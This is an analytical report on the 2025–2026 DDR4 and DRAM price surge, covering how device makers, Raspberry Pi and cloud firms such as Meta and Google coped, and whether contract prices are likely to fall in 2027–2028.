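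Cheap phones have changed in much the same way, although they use low-power memory instead of DDR4. Memory rose from 20% of a low-end phone's parts cost in the third quarter of 2025 to 54% a year later, according to Counterpoint data reported in 황's *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑* (2026). If the other parts cost the same as before, the memory became 4.7 times as expensive and the phone cost 74% more to build. A PC's other parts cost more, so pricier memory raises its total cost by a smaller percentage. TechRadar's *RAMageddon* (2026) reports that HP put memory at about 35% of a PC's build cost, up from 15–18% a few months earlier. On the same assumption, that PC cost 26–31% more to build.

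Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, has been unusually open about passing the cost on to customers. Its Pi 4 and Pi 5 boards use LPDDR4. In December 2025, it raised the price of the 4 GB Pi 5 from $60 to $70 (Raspberry Pi, 2025). In February, it announced another $15 increase, which *More memory-driven price rises* (Raspberry Pi, 2026) attributes to AI data centres competing for factory capacity. In April, it added $25 more, bringing the total increase to $50, and said that LPDDR4 had become seven times as expensive in a year. The company's explanation is plausible, because the price of four benchmark DDR4 chips rose by $57.40 in the year to April.

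The price of the 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5 rose from $120 to $385 by November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Raspberry Pi 5 price hike* (2026). It cost $210 more than the 8 GB version, or about $26 per extra gigabyte, close to the $28 contract price of a benchmark chip.

Raspberry Pi's customers kept buying despite higher prices. Direct sales of the Pi 5 rose 47% in the first half of the year, and demand for the 8 GB boards kept growing. Other makers of small computers may be doing worse. *DRAM pricing is killing the hobbyist SBC market* (Geerling, 2026) reports that several of them put memory at more than half of a board's cost. Geerling thought the hobbyist market for boards with more memory was dying.

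### Multi-year contracts

In early 2026, Samsung and SK hynix asked customers for quarterly contracts instead of longer ones because they expected prices to keep rising, according to *Samsung and SK Hynix are jacking up DRAM prices* (Maruccia, 2026). A supplier that fixed its price for a year in January would have missed most of the increase.

By the summer, manufacturers were more willing to sign long-term contracts. Micron had signed 16 five-year agreements by June, and *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) described a wider move toward such contracts in July. As prices rose, manufacturers had more to gain from locking them in.

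Buyers of older memory now want long contracts too. World Journal reports that Nanya's customers have asked to extend three-month contracts to three years or more, and that some of Winbond's want contracts that run until 2030. These requests show that customers fear running out of memory, but not how much they would pay for it.

A buyer's cost depends heavily on the price terms. The table shows what four chips would cost under two hypothetical agreements, one that follows the market price and one with a floor of $15 a chip and a ceiling of $22.

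| Market price per chip | Four chips, market-linked | Four chips, floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $40 | $60 |
| $20 | $80 | $80 |
| $28 | $112 | $88 |

At November's price, the ceiling saves the buyer $24 per device. If the market fell to $10, the floor would cost the buyer $20 per device, and a rival that had waited would have cheaper products. A market-linked agreement avoids that risk but secures only the supply, not the price.

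Barclays and TrendForce appear to disagree about which pricing terms are normal. In October, Barclays found that new agreements followed market prices, whereas earlier ones had price floors and ceilings, according to a post that Financiarul reproduces. Seven weeks later, TrendForce estimated that price ceilings covered nearly half of purchases.

The two statements are compatible because Barclays was describing new agreements, while TrendForce was describing all purchases, most of which were made under existing agreements. American cloud companies have ceilings that run through 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell VP pushes for DDR4 recycling for use in CXL memory* (2026). Even if no manufacturer offered another ceiling after October 2026, existing ceilings would still cover a large share of purchases for a year or more. Barclays's remark also comes between two sentences about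 Micron, so it may apply only to Micron.

Neither firm reports that manufacturers have replaced the old ceilings with market-linked terms, so their accounts don't conflict. If Barclays is right about new agreements, the share of purchases under ceilings should shrink as the old ceilings expire.

Prices under a ceiling may also still have room to rise. TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, udn reports. If half of all purchases were already at their ceilings, and both halves started at similar prices, the other half would have to rise 20–30% to produce that average. The benchmark DDR4 chip, which has no ceiling, rose only about 8% between September and November. Either other buyers without ceilings faced much larger increases than PC makers did, or prices were still rising on many purchases with ceilings.

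There is little evidence that ordinary DDR4 customers have price ceilings. The ceilings that TrendForce and Tom's Hardware describe mainly cover server memory for cloud companies, and Nanya's customers had none when their cheap 2025 contracts expired.

A signed price can also be hard to enforce. Shortly before delivery, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro have asked server customers for up to 45% more than the agreed price, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Head Topics. The British trading firm XTX Markets sued Dell in Ireland in June, alleging that Dell wanted at least $62 million, or 11%, on top of a $549 million contract.

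### Stockpiling

PC makers had stockpiled more than ten weeks' supply of memory by September 2026 because they feared worse shortages in 2027, according to Sun Media's *DDR4記憶體十年飆漲8.6倍 電腦市場現「晶片通膨」效應* (2026).

Stockpiling worked well for companies that did it early. Raspberry Pi expected its adjusted profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation to nearly double in the first half of 2026, from $19.4 million to at least $38 million. AJ Bell's *Raspberry Pi upgrades full-year outlook after 'strong' interim trading* (2026) reports that this was partly because the company was using low-density memory it had stockpiled during 2025. The company also had enough LPDDR2, an even older type of memory, to keep the prices of its oldest boards unchanged.

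Stockpiling memory is much more expensive for companies that start late. For a company that makes 10,000 four-chip devices a week, ten weeks of memory cost $660,000 in April 2025 and $11.2 million in November 2026. Raspberry Pi (2026) expected to borrow during the year to buy memory when it had the chance. Companies without that credit can't build up much stock. Borrowing is also risky, because a company that buys at $28 a chip loses money if the price falls before it uses the chips.

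### Fitting less memory

Some buyers put less memory in their products, which the trade calls "de-speccing". Dell and HP did this with some PCs early in 2026, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *메모리 대란에…엔비디아는 HBM ‘스펙’ 낮추고, 애플은 중국산 칩 테스트*. Nanya has seen both phone and PC makers do it, and 황 reports that some smaller phone makers were considering lower-grade or recycled memory. Even Nvidia was considering less HBM for a future AI processor. The practice is evidently widespread, though no one has published a count of how many models have less memory than before.

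Raspberry Pi gave customers the choice of cheaper boards with less memory. It introduced a 1 GB Pi 5 at $45 in December 2025 and a 3 GB Pi 4 at $83.75 in April 2026. The 4 GB Pi 4 cost $100 by then, so a customer who needed only 3 GB saved $16.25.

The savings are useful but small compared with the price increase. Removing one chip from the four-chip device saves $28, but the other three still cost $84, almost 13 times the $6.60 that all four cost in April 2025.

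Software also requires a minimum amount of memory, and a product with too little may lose customers to a better one. Financiarul reports that Elon Musk first said Tesla had halved the memory of its AI5 chip, then announced 96 GB so that Tesla would not fall behind competitors. Barclays regarded de-speccing, or cutting the memory in products, as a temporary measure.

### Changing the design, or keeping the old one

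Redesigning a product for DDR5 saved very little on memory in 2026. A 16Gb DDR5 chip cost about $52 in October in large transactions, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). Two chips provide 4 GB for $104, compared with $110 for four DDR4 chips that month. If the redesign cost $500,000, the company would have to sell about 83,000 devices to recover it from the $6 saved on each. The two prices come from different surveys, so the $6 saving is uncertain.

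A better reason to redesign for DDR5 is that manufacturers will still be making it in five years. That matters to a company planning a new product but does little for one that needs to cut costs this quarter.

Buying the same type of memory from another supplier is easier. Raspberry Pi spent 2026 approving new suppliers, but this helped less with the boards that have the most memory. BusinessCloud reports that some major suppliers had already warned of limits on high-density LPDDR4. In November, chief executive Eben Upton attributed the latest price increase for the 16 GB board to a lack of alternative supply.

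Many companies avoid the redesign. Nanya's president has noticed phone and PC makers selling existing models for longer. This saves the cost of developing and testing a replacement, and customers may accept an older design if a new one would cost more. But makers of models that use DDR4 have to keep buying it, which prolongs the demand that helped make the memory expensive.

### Reusing DDR4 from retired servers

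A memory module can last seven to ten years, while cloud companies usually replace a server after three to five. *Vistara*, by Gholkar, Stojkovic and colleagues, describes how Meta takes DDR4 modules out of retired servers and attaches them to new ones that use DDR5.

The new processor's memory controller can't operate DDR4, so Meta uses Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard that lets a processor reach extra memory through the kind of connection normally used for expansion cards. Meta's own chip, Vistara, receives the processor's requests over CXL and passes them to the DDR4 modules. The operating system keeps frequently used data in DDR5 and moves idle data to DDR4.

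The reused memory is much slower:

| | DDR5 in the server | Reused DDR4 over CXL |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 768 GB | 256 GB |
| Bandwidth | 614.4 GB a second | 57.6 GB a second |
| Delay when fairly busy | 234 nanoseconds | 372 nanoseconds |
| Relative cost per gigabyte | 1 | 0.13 |

This works because servers leave much of their data untouched for long periods. In Meta's advertising service, half of the memory had been idle for at least 28 minutes. Meta turns the extra memory off for programs that can't tolerate the delay.

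With these figures, 1,024 GB of mixed memory costs about 22% less than the same amount of DDR5 (768 + 256 × 0.13 = 801). Meta also needed up to 25% fewer servers for one kind of AI work, because the servers had been running out of memory before processing power. About 40% of its servers have that problem, and the others would gain less.

The cost figure presumably includes almost nothing for the old modules, but their resale value has risen. The 256 GB in one server is equivalent to 288 benchmark chips, including those for error checking. At November's contract price, 288 new chips would cost about $8,060. Used modules would sell for less, but a company that reuses them gives up the money it could have made by selling them.

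Tom's Hardware reports that Meta uses recycled DDR4 across millions of servers. Gholkar and colleagues write only that Meta deployed the system in an infrastructure with millions of servers, which doesn't mean that every server has it.

Google also removes DDR4 from retired servers and connects it to new AI servers through a special interface, according to XenoSpectrum's *退役サーバーからDDR4を回収 Googleがメモリ供給防衛へ踏み込む* (2026). A Google supply-chain director described the practice at a trade fair in Taiwan in September 2026. Google has not disclosed how many servers it has equipped this way or how the interface works.

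Meta designed its own chip because the CXL products on sale at the time used too much power, cost too much or didn't accept old DDR4 modules. Smaller companies now have more options. Penguin Solutions has announced a card, based on a Marvell controller, that takes up to eight DDR4 modules for a maximum of 1 TB of memory, according to ServerNews' *CXL-карта Penguin Solutions позволит установить DDR4 в современные ИИ-серверы*. Penguin also tests used modules for customers who want to reuse them.

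Reuse is practical mainly for companies that own many old servers. A television maker can't use server modules because it solders individual chips to a circuit board. Reuse could make DDR4 scarcer for others, because modules that Meta and Google keep never reach the second-hand market. If companies run their old servers for longer because memory is expensive, there will also be fewer modules to recover.

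### Buying less, or not at all

By December 2026 some companies in China and elsewhere were postponing purchases because memory was too expensive, according to a Nikkei report cited in Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026). World Journal reports that Chinese cloud companies had been cutting server memory orders since early in the fourth quarter. Buyers with stock can wait a while without stopping production. Contract prices had not yet fallen in response. Eastmoney reports that quarterly DRAM prices rose by more than 10%, and that DDR4, DDR3 and DDR2 all became more expensive.

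Companies that buy finished computers started waiting much earlier. In February, a South Korean brokerage received quotes of 90–100 million won for a server that had cost 30 million in November, according to ZDNet Korea's *3000만원하던 서버 한 대가 1억?* (2026). Hospitals there were delaying decisions on PCs and servers. A New York bank that normally replaced about 7,000 laptops a year used monitoring to find that only 600 needed replacing. An executive at Lakeside Software, which sells this kind of monitoring, gave that example in TechRadar's *RAMageddon*, so it is probably unusually favourable.

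PC makers have cut production as a result. The research firm Gartner forecast that PC shipments would fall 10.4% in 2026 because of memory prices, Sun Media reported in September. Counterpoint later found that third-quarter shipments were 21% lower than a year earlier, according to Head Topics. Gartner's forecast may prove too optimistic. If the four quarters are roughly equal in size and the fourth was as weak as the third, the forecast would be right only if first-half shipments were about the same as in 2025. However, the two firms may not count PCs in the same way.

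### Who can bargain?

Cloud companies have the most bargaining power because they order huge amounts and can commit to buying for years. Sims reports that in late 2025 they received about 70% of the memory they ordered, while device makers received 30–40%. Many cloud companies then also obtained price ceilings.

Large PC and phone makers have some influence because they can buy less, and memory manufacturers have to consider how much more these buyers can afford. Apple may also be able to threaten to buy from a new supplier. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports speculation that Apple tested CXMT memory partly to improve its position in talks with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Most device makers could not make that threat convincingly, because CXMT has little memory to spare.

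Drive makers can pay more than most DDR4 buyers, which helps them get chips, but they have few alternatives to bargain with. Many makers of industrial and network equipment are in the same position, and they also order less.

The smallest companies have no bargaining power. A company without a contract would have paid about $173 for four benchmark chips at the spot price on 24 November, $61 more than at the contract price. Purism, a small American maker of phones and computers, turned to eBay and bought as few as five memory chips at a time (Pritchard, 2026, *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips*).

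## Will DDR4 prices fall?

DDR4 prices have already fallen on the spot market, where the 8Gb chip dropped by about 9% in November 2026, to $42.71. Its contract price was still rising, but only slightly. Research firms expect contract prices for conventional DRAM to level off during 2027, while the largest manufacturers forecast a shortage until at least 2028. DDR4 may not follow either forecast closely, because the new factories that should eventually make DDR5 cheaper will not produce DDR4.

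### The fall in spot prices

The spot prices of three common chips changed as follows in November.

| Chip | Early November | 24 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8Gb DDR4 | about $46.80 | $43.32 | −7% |
| 16Gb DDR4 | $81.68 | $78.25 | −4% |
| 16Gb DDR5 | $60.67 | $60.83 | +0.3% |

The early prices of the two 16Gb chips are from 이, for 5 November, and the other prices are from GSMinfo. The 8Gb chip then slipped to $42.71 on 27 November, according to iXBT.

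The fall began around the time of the US midterm elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas and Georgia, where companies plan to build many data centres, and traders worried that construction would slow. On 5 November the spot price of DDR5 fell 1.09% and US chip shares fell 12.2%, their largest drop since March 2020. People in the industry said that traders were acting out of fear and that actual demand for chips had not changed.

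DDR5 prices had steadied by late November, which fits that explanation, but DDR4 prices kept falling, so the election was probably not the only cause. *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) reported on 18 November that sellers were cutting prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further cuts, and that DDR4 was the weakest part of the DRAM market. GSMinfo explains that shops and distributors were also ordering smaller batches because high prices had put off consumers.

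### Why can contract prices still rise?

The spot price of $42.71 was 53% above November's contract price of $28. A PC maker that rejected a manufacturer's offer and bought on the spot market would have paid almost $15 more per chip. Manufacturers could therefore ask for slightly higher contract prices in the next round of talks, even though spot prices were falling.

The spot price would have to fall another 34% to reach $28. At November's pace, that would take about four months, until roughly the end of March 2027. 이 writes that in past downturns, spot prices fell first and contract prices followed some months later. As the gap between the two narrows, customers find it easier to demand a lower price or postpone an order.

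Contract prices can fall before the gap between spot and contract prices closes. A PC maker with ten weeks of memory in its warehouse can refuse an increase without buying anything on the spot market. A closed gap does not guarantee a fall either. The two prices were almost equal in the autumn of 2025, and the contract price then quadrupled.

### What happened after the spring dip?

DDR4 spot prices also weakened in the spring of 2026. The price of the 16Gb chip fell about 5% in a month, its first monthly drop since the rally began. Kundu attributes the drop to distributors selling memory they had stockpiled, and to some distributors' alarm over TurboQuant, a Google technique for compressing the data that AI models keep in memory. If AI models needed less memory, the distributors' stock would lose value.

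The price of the 8Gb chip barely fell, from $33.02 in early March to $32.00 in May, when TrendForce described most DDR4 buyers as waiting to see what would happen. By 28 July it had risen 31%, to $42.08. Contract prices rose from $13 in March to $21 in June, so a company that put off buying 100,000 chips under contract for those three months paid an extra $800,000.

The November fall could last longer than the spring one. In the spring, DDR5 fell much more than DDR4, by nearly 30% according to Kundu's supply-chain sources, and traders' worries about AI demand soon passed. In November, DDR4 fell without DDR5. In early March, the spot price of the 8Gb chip was also 154% above the contract price, so manufacturers had much more room to raise contract prices than they did in November. Chinese cloud companies were also cutting orders for server memory in November.

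### TrendForce's two scenarios

At a presentation in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast DRAM price growth for each quarter to the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The forecast covers conventional DRAM as a whole. The last column applies the same increases to the benchmark DDR4 chip, starting from its November price of $28.

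| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast increase | A $28 chip would cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5–10% | $29.40–30.80 |
| 2nd | 3–8% | $30.30–33.30 |
| 3rd | 0–5% | $30.30–34.90 |
| 4th | 0–5% | $30.30–36.70 |

A week later, TrendForce lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue and said prices might not rise at all in the second half, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). In that case, the chip in the table would end the year at $30.30–33.30. TrendForce still expected DRAM revenue to reach $1.153 trillion in 2027, 69% more than in 2026.

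TrendForce has since described a base case and a pessimistic one, which 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* sets out in detail. In the base case, increases shrink through 2027, prices level off in the second half, and contract prices fall across the board from the first quarter of 2028. TrendForce makes these assumptions:

- makers of consumer electronics cannot afford to pay more for memory
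- North American cloud companies buy most of the server memory that Chinese cloud companies no longer want
- growth in server shipments slows in 2028, because of stricter US policy on data centres, limited electricity and possibly less financing from Nvidia for "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI processors
- manufacturers keep increasing output as they open factories and move to newer processes

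In the pessimistic case, growth in server shipments slows in 2027. Server makers cut their orders further, and companies throughout the supply chain use up their stock instead of buying. Neoclouds invest less or merge, and the US government imposes broader export controls on AI chips. Contract prices then start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

The two dates are only one quarter apart. The scenarios differ more in how fast prices fall, which depends partly on how much stock buyers hold. Suppose a PC maker has ten weeks of memory and cuts this to four over one quarter. It uses 13 weeks' worth in that quarter but buys only seven, so its orders drop by 46% even though it makes as many PCs as before. Stockpiling raised prices in 2025 and 2026, and running down those stocks could lower them.

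A small fall in server orders could also remove the shortage. In July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimated that supply in 2026 was only 1–2% below demand. DIGITIMES has estimated that almost 60% of DRAM capacity goes to servers, according to Outlook Respawn's *AI memory demand could cut consumer supply by 70 in 2027*. If server customers needed 10% less, they would free almost 6% of all capacity, several times the shortfall.

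Independent evidence supports treating 2028 as the uncertain year. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that builders had started work on about 75% of the US data centres due to open in 2027. For 2028, companies plan another 62.2 gigawatts of data centres, but they have not started building much of it, and about 30% of it is in Texas. A new permit rule would therefore have little effect on memory orders for 2027 but could have a large effect on orders for 2028.

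### Who expects a longer shortage?

The three largest manufacturers all expect the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. In July, Samsung said it would last through 2028 (DIGITIMES). SK hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed his company's capacity beyond 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix says 2027 will be the worst year for memory shortage*). In early December, Micron's Sanjay Mehrotra told investors that supply would be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (ABC Money, *Micron's Memory Supply Shortage to Persist to 2028, Buyback Returns*, 2026).

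These executives see orders that outsiders can't, but they also benefit when people believe them. A customer who expects a worse shortage is more likely to sign a long contract at today's prices, and Samsung was trying to move 60–70% of its capacity into such contracts when it made its forecast. SK hynix's chief executive spoke on the day the company raised $26.5 billion from US investors. Micron's shares rose about 6% on the day of Mehrotra's remarks.

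Customers' signed contracts are better evidence than manufacturers' predictions. By December, Micron had 26 long-term agreements, some running beyond 2031, backed by about $32 billion in cash and other financial commitments. Customers would probably not have agreed to these terms if they expected a glut next year. But $32 billion is less than Micron's revenue in a single quarter of 2026, and customers who fear running out can misjudge the market as easily as anyone else.

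Long-term agreements could also make prices fall faster for buyers without one. Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output by October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron CEO Says 'We Cannot Fulfill The Demand'*. Suppose a customer normally buys 100 chips, 75 of them under an agreement that obliges it to pay. If it needs only 85, it still takes the 75 and cuts its other purchases from 25 to 10. A 15% drop in its demand becomes a 60% drop in its purchases at ordinary contract prices, which DRAMeXchange's benchmark measures.

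Banks mostly agree with the manufacturers. Citi predicted on 4 November that memory would remain in short supply throughout 2027. All six firms listed by Asianet Newsable recommended Micron's shares in the autumn, with price targets between $1,200 and $2,100. The shares closed at about $713 in early December, so investors evidently had less confidence that the boom would last. Banks sell research to investors and may also want business from the companies they write about, which can make them slow to predict a downturn.

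이데일리 reports an analyst's prediction that the average selling price of DRAM at Samsung and SK hynix will be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026, but much of that increase has already happened. If the benchmark DDR4 chip costs $28 in December, its average price for 2026 will be about $21.10. If it then stayed at $28 throughout 2027, its average would still be 33% higher than in 2026. A 40% rise would require an average of $29.50, which is also consistent with TrendForce's forecast.

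Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that AI hardware would be in short supply for another two to three years, and TechRadar's *RAM is getting pricier than ever* took this to include memory. Expensive memory reduces PC sales, which hurts Intel, so Tan has less reason to exaggerate the shortage than a memory manufacturer does. But strong demand for AI hardware helps Intel sell server processors, and Tan made no forecast about DDR4.

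Taiwanese module makers also expect a longer shortage. In September, Han reported that Team Group expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027, as manufacturers committed more of their output to long-term agreements. Apacer expects shortages to continue into 2027 and had built up $383 million of inventory by mid-2026. A 10% rise or fall in prices would change the value of that inventory by about $38 million.

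Computer makers, by contrast, buy memory, so they would like their suppliers and other buyers to expect lower prices. Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, has accused memory manufacturers of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.

Research firms have less at stake because they sell their data to both sides. Several agree with TrendForce that the market will ease in 2027. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly that year, with a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). IDC (2026) was more pessimistic in June, before Chinese cloud companies cut their orders, and expected the imbalance to last beyond 2027 in the most important parts of the market.

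### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

TrendForce greatly underestimated the price rise when it was accelerating. The table compares its forecasts with what it later reported.

| Quarter and type of memory | First forecast | Revised forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th quarter 2025, conventional DRAM | 8–13% | 18–23% | 45–50% |
| 1st quarter 2026, conventional DRAM | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% |
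| 2nd quarter 2026, PC memory | 43–48% | none | 45–50% |

TrendForce itself raised its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 and said at the time that it would probably have to raise it again. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) gives the result for that quarter and the revised forecast for the first quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) gives TrendForce's earlier forecast of 55–60%, made around the start of the first quarter. Prices then rose by almost 40 percentage points more than forecast.

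TrendForce's forecasts have been more accurate since growth slowed. For PC memory, its second-quarter forecast was only about two points too low, and it raised its third-quarter forecast only once, by three points. For the fourth quarter, SMM's *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend* reports a forecast that conventional DRAM prices will rise 10–15%, and TrendForce repeated that range in mid-November.

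Prices may not beat the forecasts for 2027, even though all these errors were in the same direction. A forecaster who adjusts gradually to new information will be too low while price growth is speeding up and too high when prices turn down. TrendForce has already lowered its outlook for 2027. In July it expected the supply gap to widen that year, but less than four months later it expected price increases to shrink to zero by the second half of 2027. It had warned in July that cloud companies might run short of cash, but it could not have known about the election result or the new export controls.

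Others overestimated the rise in DDR4 prices. In July, Club386 relayed a DIGITIMES report that 8Gb DDR4 contract prices could rise by more than 50% in the third quarter, but the benchmark rose only 24%. The forecast was closer for Nanya's customers, whose average price rose by more than 60%, partly because cheap contracts had expired.

Forecasters have predicted the direction of prices more reliably than the size of the changes. In December 2025, Team Group's general manager expected supply to worsen in the first half of 2026 and prices not to return to normal until at least 2027, according to TweakTown's *RAM price increases and shortages have only just started, TeamGroup says*. He was right about the first half, when the benchmark chip at least doubled in price. In March 2026, a Counterpoint analyst said there was "no scenario" in which prices would correct "in the second half" as long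 as the largest cloud companies kept buying. PC Gamer took this to mean the second half of 2027. If the analyst meant 2026, the forecast has so far been right for contract prices.

It is harder to predict when the market will turn. In December 2024, with the benchmark chip at $1.35, the South Korean analyst Park Yoo-ak expected DRAM supply to grow faster than demand until the second quarter of 2025 and prices to fall by more than the market expected, according to 聯合新聞網's *DRAM價格四個月崩跌逾35% 陸廠價格戰、需求不振夾殺*. The price never went below $1.35, and it began its long climb in April 2025. The difference between a forecast that prices will fall in the fourth quarter of 2027 and one that they will fall in the first quarter of 2028 therefore deserves little weight.

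### Why DDR4 could fall before DDR5

SK hynix plans to start production at a new factory in Yongin in February 2027, and Samsung plans to open one in July 2027, according to Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands*. SK hynix should open a second in late 2028, and Samsung two more around 2029. TrendForce expected in July that new factories would not add much output until 2028. The factories will make HBM, DDR5 and other recent products, so DDR4 buyers will benefit only indirectly.

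The price of DDR4 depends more on how quickly demand disappears, how quickly the largest manufacturers cut output and how much the smaller ones add. Suppose buyers want 105 chips and the industry makes 100, half of them at the three largest manufacturers. The next year, those three make 20% fewer and the others make 30% more:

- supply rises from 100 to 105 (40 + 65)
- if buyers still want 105, the shortage ends and the price has no particular reason to rise or fall
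- if buyers want 10% less, about ten chips are left over and the price falls

TrendForce forecasts that manufacturers will make substantially more consumer DRAM in 2027 than in 2026, though still less than in 2024, GSMinfo reports. Most of the increase will presumably come from Taiwan, where Winbond and PSMC are due to add some output before Nanya's new factory opens.

Demand for DDR4 could fall quickly because it now depends heavily on data-centre drives. A cloud company that buys fewer drives also buys fewer of the DDR4 chips inside them, even though it may still want all the DDR5 it can get for its servers. TrendForce expects a surplus of NAND flash, the storage memory in these drives, in 2027 because of weaker overall demand and higher output, but it expects DRAM in general to remain tight. Drives with DDR5 controllers will reduce DDR4 demand further, but probably not before late 2027.

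Some companies bought DDR4 in 2025 and 2026 that they would otherwise have bought in later years. A company that received an end-of-life notice in 2025 and bought three years' supply does not need to order again until 2028. By then, it may have replaced the product with one that uses DDR5. DDR5 buyers have also built up stock, but they have had no reason to buy enough for a product's whole remaining life.

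Few ordinary DDR4 customers seem to have long-term agreements with minimum prices, so manufacturers have little protection if these customers demand lower prices. DDR4 prices fell much faster than DDR5 prices in the last downturn. Between July and November 2024, the benchmark DDR4 chip fell 35.7%, from $2.10 to $1.35, while the 16Gb DDR5 chip fell 16.1%, from $4.65 to $3.90.

Cheap DDR4 from CXMT probably explains much of that difference. CXMT now mostly makes newer memory, so DDR4 prices should fall more slowly next time. Even if they fell 35.7% again, a $28 chip would cost $18, more than 13 times its price in March 2025.

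### What would keep DDR4 scarce?

Demand for DDR4 may shrink slowly, because industrial computers, network equipment and cars that use it will stay in production for years. The manufacturers also predict that the DDR5 shortage will last through 2028. If it does, PC owners would have a reason to keep their old machines, which would support DDR4 prices.

The largest manufacturers could also leave the market faster than the smaller ones can replace them, especially if the Taiwanese companies use their new capacity for more profitable products.

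A fall in the DDR4 price would reduce supply. In September, DDR4's premium over DDR5 was probably already too small to make up for the lower output of a DDR4 wafer. If DDR4 got cheaper and DDR5 didn't, manufacturers would have even more reason to convert their remaining DDR4 lines to DDR5, and buyers who still needed DDR4 could face another shortage a year or two later. The price is more likely to stay down if DDR5 gets cheaper too, because manufacturers would then gain less by switching.
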